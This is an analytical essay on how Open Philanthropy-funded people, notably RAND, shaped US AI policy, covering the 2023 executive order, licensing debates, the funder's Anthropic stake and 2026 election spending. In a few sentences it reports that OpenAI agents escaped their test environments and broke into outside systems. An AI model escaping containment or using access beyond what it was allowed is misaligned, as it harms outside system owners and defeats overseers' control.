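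The order's legal basis is a more telling match. The order cites the Defense Production Act without naming a provision, but Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that section 4.2 of the order relied mainly on section 705 of the Act. Their reasons were that the order repeats that section's language about "information, reports, or records" and that the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, described the reporting as a survey under the Act. Section 705 is 50 USC 4555, the provision in the April plan. The Commerce Department had used it mostly to survey industries that matter to defence, and had last surveyed AI in 1994.

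Someone at the White House may have read the plan, or government lawyers may have found the provision on their own. They would have had few others to choose from, and Bullock and colleagues put the Defense Production Act first in their list of existing powers. Still, two groups are less likely to arrive separately at the same unusual legal device than at a common worry about dangerous models.

The largest difference between the plan and the order is that the order did not require licences. This doesn't show that the White House disliked licensing, because an executive order could adopt the plan's reporting requirements much more easily than its licensing requirements. Bullock and colleagues asked whether a president could set up full oversight of the plan's three stages (hardware, creation and proliferation) without Congress, and their short answer was "no".

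### Politico's second article and RAND's reply

Politico returned to the subject in December 2023 with *Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order*. Politico had a recording of a RAND meeting, held days before the signing, at which Matheny told staff that RAND had helped the White House draft the order. According to a letter from Cruz (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Politico reported that a senior information scientist, which was Alstott's title, and others at RAND had supplied "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting duties.

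This is far better evidence than any comparison of texts, because the head of the organisation was describing its work to his own staff.

RAND's spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz took this as an attempt to play down the work, but the two descriptions are compatible, since an initial recommendation can be several pages of draft text. *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), DailyAI's retelling, described the work as "drafting the final documents", which goes beyond both. It also quoted Hiday's general defence that RAND exists to research important topics and share what it learns with policymakers.

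An AI researcher quoted anonymously by Politico said that RAND had turned from a "technical assistance operation" into an "influence operation" by being the "initial recommender" of key provisions instead of helping the administration with its own priorities. Liberty Nation reprinted the criticism.

The distinction is sound but hard to apply here. Officials who already want to track powerful models may ask an outside expert how to do it, and the expert may then be the first to recommend a particular clause. The criticism is much stronger if RAND raised the concern as well as proposing the remedy. The officials' requests and RAND's drafts would show whether it did. Who paid for the drafting also matters. The government regularly pays RAND for advice, and few people would object to a federal contract covering this work. If Matheny used Open Philanthropy's grants for it, a private donor paid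 for the writing of federal policy, even though the donor never saw a draft.

People outside RAND also had access to the government. At the June House hearing, Rumman Chowdhury of Harvard argued that "Terminator"-style dangers were very far off and that Congress should deal with present harms, such as algorithms wrongly denying patients care. Clément Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, warned that restricting open science would slow the United States more than China. But testifying in public is a weaker form of access than sending draft text to the people writing an order.

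### Senator Cruz's letters

Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024. He asked RAND to explain by 27 September its part in the order, name everyone who had advised on it, and list its federal funding for work on AI or misinformation. He alleged that RAND had close ties to companies that stood to gain from the order, and that the order continued an effort by the administration to censor Americans online.

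He got the core of the RAND story right, and took it from Politico. Several details are wrong or doubtful:

- He wrote that Matheny was one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects part of the company's board. Matheny had joined by September 2023, but Anthropic has stated that he stepped down that December, to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Cruz's source was the company's announcement from a year earlier.
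- He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. It is not part of either company.
- He put Open Philanthropy's 2023 funding at $16 million, all for AI risk. Politico had counted $15.5 million and assigned $10 million of it to biosecurity. Cruz cited two grants with "emerging technology" in their titles, so he may have been adding up different awards.
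- He wrote that the order let officials monitor every company developing an AI model, or even considering it. The duties in section 4.2 applied only to the most powerful models and the largest computing clusters.

The mistake about the trust matters less than it seems, because Matheny did hold the seat on 30 October 2023, when Biden signed the order, and RAND was helping to draft rules for Anthropic, among others. Hiday told Politico that RAND had reviewed the seat for conflicts and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee". That addresses personal profit, but not the awkwardness of helping to oversee a company while advising the government on how to regulate it. Matheny's departure from the trust suggests that he or RAND came to see the problem.

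The censorship charge is much weaker. Cruz based it on separate RAND research on misinformation, some of it done for the Department of Homeland Security. Matheny had mentioned "massive disinformation attacks" to the House committee as one possible misuse of the largest models, but none of Alstott's six recommendations concerns what people may say or read online.

Cruz also wrote to federal agencies in 2024 about the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which Matheny had used to hire Buchanan. He named Moskovitz and, according to the Washington Examiner, raised "reasonable concerns" that such staff shaped policy for their organisations' funders. He also claimed that large AI companies were influencing the administration from the inside. The question about a donor's influence is fair, but the claim about the companies treats them and the donor as one, as the letter to Matheny had done. When the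 newspaper returned to the subject in April 2026, Cruz's office did not respond to it, and the article included no response from Matheny.

### What became of the order

The Commerce Department had begun requiring reports by the end of January 2024, but six months later it had published no rule and almost no details. Republican officials and some industry groups questioned whether the Defense Production Act allowed the reporting duties. Nobody had sued at that point, and Bullock and colleagues thought the public arguments they had heard were legally dubious.

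President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. RAND researchers had warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn it and had urged Congress to consider something more permanent. Cruz quoted that passage against them.

In May 2026 Trump was considering an executive order to set up a working group on testing advanced models before release, Nusca (2026) reported in *Trump's AI policies sound oh so familiar*. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said companies should release models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Alstott's testimony had included the idea of reviewing models before release, but the 2023 order barely used it. Alstott had compared such a review to the government's checks on rocket launches. The advocacy group Encode linked the administration's change of mind to Anthropic's Mythos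 and other models that could threaten cybersecurity.

The Trump administration had dismissed its predecessor's safety work as burdensome, and it seems unlikely to have taken instructions from Open Philanthropy's grantees. Officials seem to have turned to testing this time because of what the models could do. The government's new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI still depended largely on the companies' cooperation, whereas Alstott had wanted the government to be able to block a model's release.

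## Does the money bend the policy?

RAND's part in the 2023 executive order shows that people funded by Open Philanthropy could get close to an official text, but not whether the money made policy worse. Critics say it did, because the focus on catastrophic risk draws attention away from the harms AI already causes, because licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors, and because the funder gains when those companies do well. Some of these charges could be true and others false, since owning shares in the companies doesn't determine whether a donor distorts the agenda or backs sensible rules.

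### Catastrophic risk and present harms

Deborah Raji, who studies harms from AI at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico in 2023 that the network's fixation on speculative dangers was "almost like a caricature". She feared it would lead to unsuitable policies while AI systems were already spreading bias and misinformation and weakening privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the catastrophic scenarios "speculative science fiction".

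Hiday, answering for RAND, said that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. Venkatasubramanian replied, in effect, that Congress can't, because he thought it would give AI one burst of attention and then move on. Both may be right, since funding more researchers doesn't give Congress more time to legislate.

The outlet's later article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, gives some evidence of crowding out. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, thought the people warning him about extinction were sincere, but said very few of them asked him to regulate biased facial recognition. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers, said her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had repeatedly pushed staff towards "global catastrophic biological risks" to win more grants from Open Philanthropy. The center replied that it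 had worked on large biological threats long before its first such grant, in 2016, and that Open Philanthropy had not funded it to study existential risks. Connell's account is the most direct testimony that the money changed what people studied, but it concerns biosecurity rather than AI, and the center disputes it. Other researchers made similar complaints anonymously because they feared losing their funding.

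Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and former effective altruist, said that technologists who disagreed with the movement had no comparable funding or organisations. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied that focusing on catastrophe did not mean dismissing other research, and that people had called the group's pandemic work speculative before Covid-19. Cari Tuna said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) that bias and job disruption deserve attention, but that her organisation's comparative advantage lies in the safety of increasingly capable systems. That is a good reason for one donor to specialise, but it doesn't answer Hanson, because when one donor pays for much of a field, the whole field can end up with the same specialty.

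Later events count against the strong version of the charge. The 2023 executive order had sections on workers, civil rights and privacy as well as the reporting duties. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in the November 2026 midterms, and 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their choice. So present harms did get attention, though the harms that moved voters were mostly not the ones Raji had named. Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute, found that the AI ethics camp, whose concerns are closest to Raji's, had influence but no money in the elections.

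The "science fiction" part of the charge has become less convincing than the rest. In July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into outside systems. This was far from a catastrophe, but safety researchers had been warning about this kind of failure.

### Would licensing protect OpenAI and Anthropic?

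Raji also argued that only some companies could cope with licensing, so it would entrench the existing leaders. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. The worry was easy to believe because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt licensing.

Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, argued the opposite. He told Politico that rules for the most powerful models would burden companies that have vast resources, and would help start-ups and independent researchers whose less dangerous systems the rules would not cover.

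Levine and Raji were mostly talking about different start-ups. The licensing plan of April 2023 covered only very expensive training runs, so it would not have applied to a small firm building an app. A small firm trying to train a rival to the best models would have needed a licence before it had earned anything, so it would have felt the cost more than OpenAI did. How much this matters depends on what a licence costs compared with the training run, and neither Raji nor Levine gave a figure.

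Hanson said that many effective altruists think a few closely watched companies are safer than many, and so are not eager to reduce concentration in the industry. This point is more awkward for the defenders because, if he is right, some supporters of licensing would accept less competition for the sake of safety, or even welcome it, without wanting to enrich OpenAI.

The companies' positions did not fit the charge. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a June 2023 tweet that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". A tweet is weaker evidence than a lobbying record, but this was an odd thing to write if Anthropic expected to be one of the winners. In 2024 IBM and Meta led a loose campaign against strict safety rules, with support from Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that such rules would hand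 America's lead to China. Meta had a particular reason to object because it let anyone download its models, and the April plan was strictest about that practice. Licensing might have helped companies that keep their models closed, but it would not have helped big technology companies in general.

The campaign worked, and Congress never passed a licensing law. Lieu, who had said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out, now wanted to know what specific harm a law would prevent. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the House AI Task Force, called licensing "the wrong path" in April 2024 and thought more of his colleagues agreed.

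The safety groups had only just begun to lobby directly. *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* (Borderlon, February 2024) reported that the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety registered their first lobbyists late in 2023. Each spent close to $100,000 in the last quarter of that year. Both had donors with ties to the AI industry, such as Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, backed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Center for AI Policy wanted permits for high-risk systems, liability for severe harms and a power to pause projects in an emergency.

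Meta disclosed about $19 million in federal lobbying for 2023, or nearly $5 million a quarter, some 25 times what the two nonprofits spent together. OpenAI disclosed only about $260,000 for the whole year. The company figures cover every subject, not only AI. The safety groups therefore spent far less than the technology giants and roughly as much as the AI start-ups they were supposedly helping. Lobbying was also the smallest part of the network's spending. Open Philanthropy had put far more into think tanks and fellows, none of which counts as lobbying in the disclosures.

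### What the funder stands to gain

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Levine said the money was for safety work and bought no equity, so the donor would not have profited from OpenAI's later success through that grant. People around the two organisations also had business ties, as is common in Silicon Valley. Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, in 2016, and Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI.

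Anthropic is the harder case. Moskovitz was among the investors who put $124 million into the company in 2021. When Politico wrote about the network two years later, Luke Muehlhauser, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Holden Karnofsky, formerly Open Philanthropy's chief executive and by then its director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once roomed with her brother Dario, who runs the company.

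Levine replied that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. But a director has duties to the company whether or not he owns shares, and Muehlhauser was also helping to fund people who proposed rules for it. Karnofsky's position was more serious. Anthropic's seven founders had promised to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued that 80% at $112 billion, at the price of the company's stock market listing in November 2026, which would leave the founders about $28 billion between them. Nobody could have foreseen that sum in 2023, but a founder's stake was already a large financial interest for Karnofsky's family.

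Levine's denial that anyone involved acted for money may well be true, but conflict-of-interest rules exist because outsiders can't check motives.

Moskovitz's own financial interest is easier to assess, because he gave it up. In 2023 he promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it, according to a New York Times report that Matrice Jacobine (2026) reproduced at length in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a compiled reference page, puts the stake at $500 million. Levine, speaking for the couple, would not name the nonprofit.

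The commentator Bass (2026) claimed on X that the Good Ventures Foundation held the Anthropic shares, that they had grown to more than $7.7 billion by September 2026, and that they made up most of its portfolio. Nobody seems to have confirmed this. The growth is plausible, since investors valued Anthropic at about $61.5 billion in March 2025 and close to $1 trillion in September 2026, roughly sixteen times as much. The claim that the shares made up most of the portfolio is more doubtful. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists total assets of $7.94 billion in the 2024 tax filing, before the transfer. If those assets held their value, Anthropic shares would be about half of the total.

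If Bass is roughly right, the transfer replaced a personal interest with an institutional one. A 10% change in Anthropic's share price would change the foundation's assets by about $770 million, more than the roughly $580 million Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety by late 2025. The foundation, which pays for much of the outside scrutiny of AI companies, would therefore have more to spend when Anthropic did well.

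The listing makes this problem easier to solve, because public shares are simple to sell. A foundation that sold its shares and bought a broad index fund would remove most of the conflict. Some holders have to wait. Pollard reported that many Anthropic employees could not sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Once the nonprofit is free to sell, keeping a large stake will be a choice, and the couple's spokesman will find it harder to decline to say who owns it.

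Coefficient Giving has a conflict-of-interest policy that bars staff from trading in companies on a restricted list and encourages would-be board members to consider observer seats instead. These rules are sensible for employees, but they do little about the conflict of interest that arises when a donor's endowment depends on a company.

A larger dependence, on fortunes made from AI, may be coming. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger said that his organisation was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Smith nevertheless described it as a favourite of Anthropic executives and one of the two main places where the new AI fortunes were likely to go. Berger said he had basically no idea how much would come. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), Stan pointed out that money for independent scrutiny of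 AI was coming to depend on the share prices of the companies under scrutiny. Her example was Redwood Research, which had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving and helped to investigate OpenAI's escaped agents. It will be a harder test when a grantee has to investigate Anthropic itself rather than a competitor such as OpenAI.

So far the people around this money have not acted like shareholders protecting an investment. On the day of the listing, Moskovitz said that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and every other leading developer should slow down. That could be self-interest, since a slowdown for everyone would suit a company already in front, but self-interest less easily explains why safety advocates attacked Anthropic alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knew thought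 it the company most likely "to get everyone killed". More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters that day. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nobel and Turing prize winners signed a statement calling the company unsafe. The Center for AI Safety, which appears to have been involved, received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022.

### The critics of 2026

In 2023 the best-known critics were researchers who wanted the government to do more about AI, starting with the harms people already suffered. By September 2026, Trump administration officials who wanted the government to do less had become the loudest critics. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to bully the military into submission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, called its ideology "dangerous".

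The two groups criticise the same network for opposite reasons. Raji feared that it would spare AI companies the rules they most needed, while the officials feared it would burden them with too many. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the administration worried about losing ground to China and about a fall in AI stocks. Critics called the administration's campaign a distraction from public concern about AI. That concern was already widespread, and few people can have got it from a Horizon fellow. Forlini cited a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

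Conservative outlets supplied more detailed accusations. Crozier (2026) wrote in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic backed supposedly independent organisations that warned about AI. Bass went further and alleged a self-reinforcing cycle in which Anthropic's rising shares pay for frightening journalism and for evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models, and the fear then helps Anthropic. He called for a congressional investigation. His post describes an incentive but gives no example of METR softening a finding about Anthropic.

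Wang (2026) made the most specific case in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper. In July, some 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the letter, and Wang traced both to effective altruism through past jobs, donations and funders. For example, one of Guidelight's founders advises an institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.

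These connections are real, and readers of the letter could reasonably want to know about them, but they don't establish Wang's main claim, that someone planned the campaign in advance. Wang linked Guidelight's other founder, Steven Adler, to Anthropic through a donation to a political committee that gets most of its money, indirectly, from the company. A month later, Adler told Nolan that Anthropic did not speak for the safety community at all.

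Wang's chronology also supports a simpler explanation, that the escape of OpenAI's agents prompted the bills. Two days after the companies disclosed the escape, Lieu introduced a bill to require a kill switch for AI systems, and Obernolte introduced an amended bill on advanced AI the same day. In 2024 both men had doubted that Congress needed to act against such dangers. Wang noted that Anthropic ranks first among Obernolte's campaign contributors and second among Lieu's, which may have made them more receptive. But Lieu's press release cited the escape, and he had asked in 2024 for this kind of concrete threat.

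### Money in elections

By the 2026 midterms, safety donors had moved openly into politics. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported in October that safety groups and individuals had spent $48 million on the races. Some donors told her they feared industry money would frighten candidates into silence. After the election, Gage counted only AI-focused super PACs and found $44.4 million for the safety and populist side and $27.9 million for the groups that favour lighter regulation. (Super PACs may spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.) The industry's main network lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in the same election, so it is hard to say how much the money mattered.

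AI companies and their investors supplied much of the money on both sides. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that they and their executives gave more than $180 million to super PACs and undisclosed-donor groups before the midterms. Anthropic alone gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the main safety network, according to Gage. US law bars charitable foundations such as Good Ventures, but not Anthropic, from paying for campaigns. Anyone worried about regulatory capture can now examine a company's own political spending without having to trace its interest through a donor, a think tank and a fellow.
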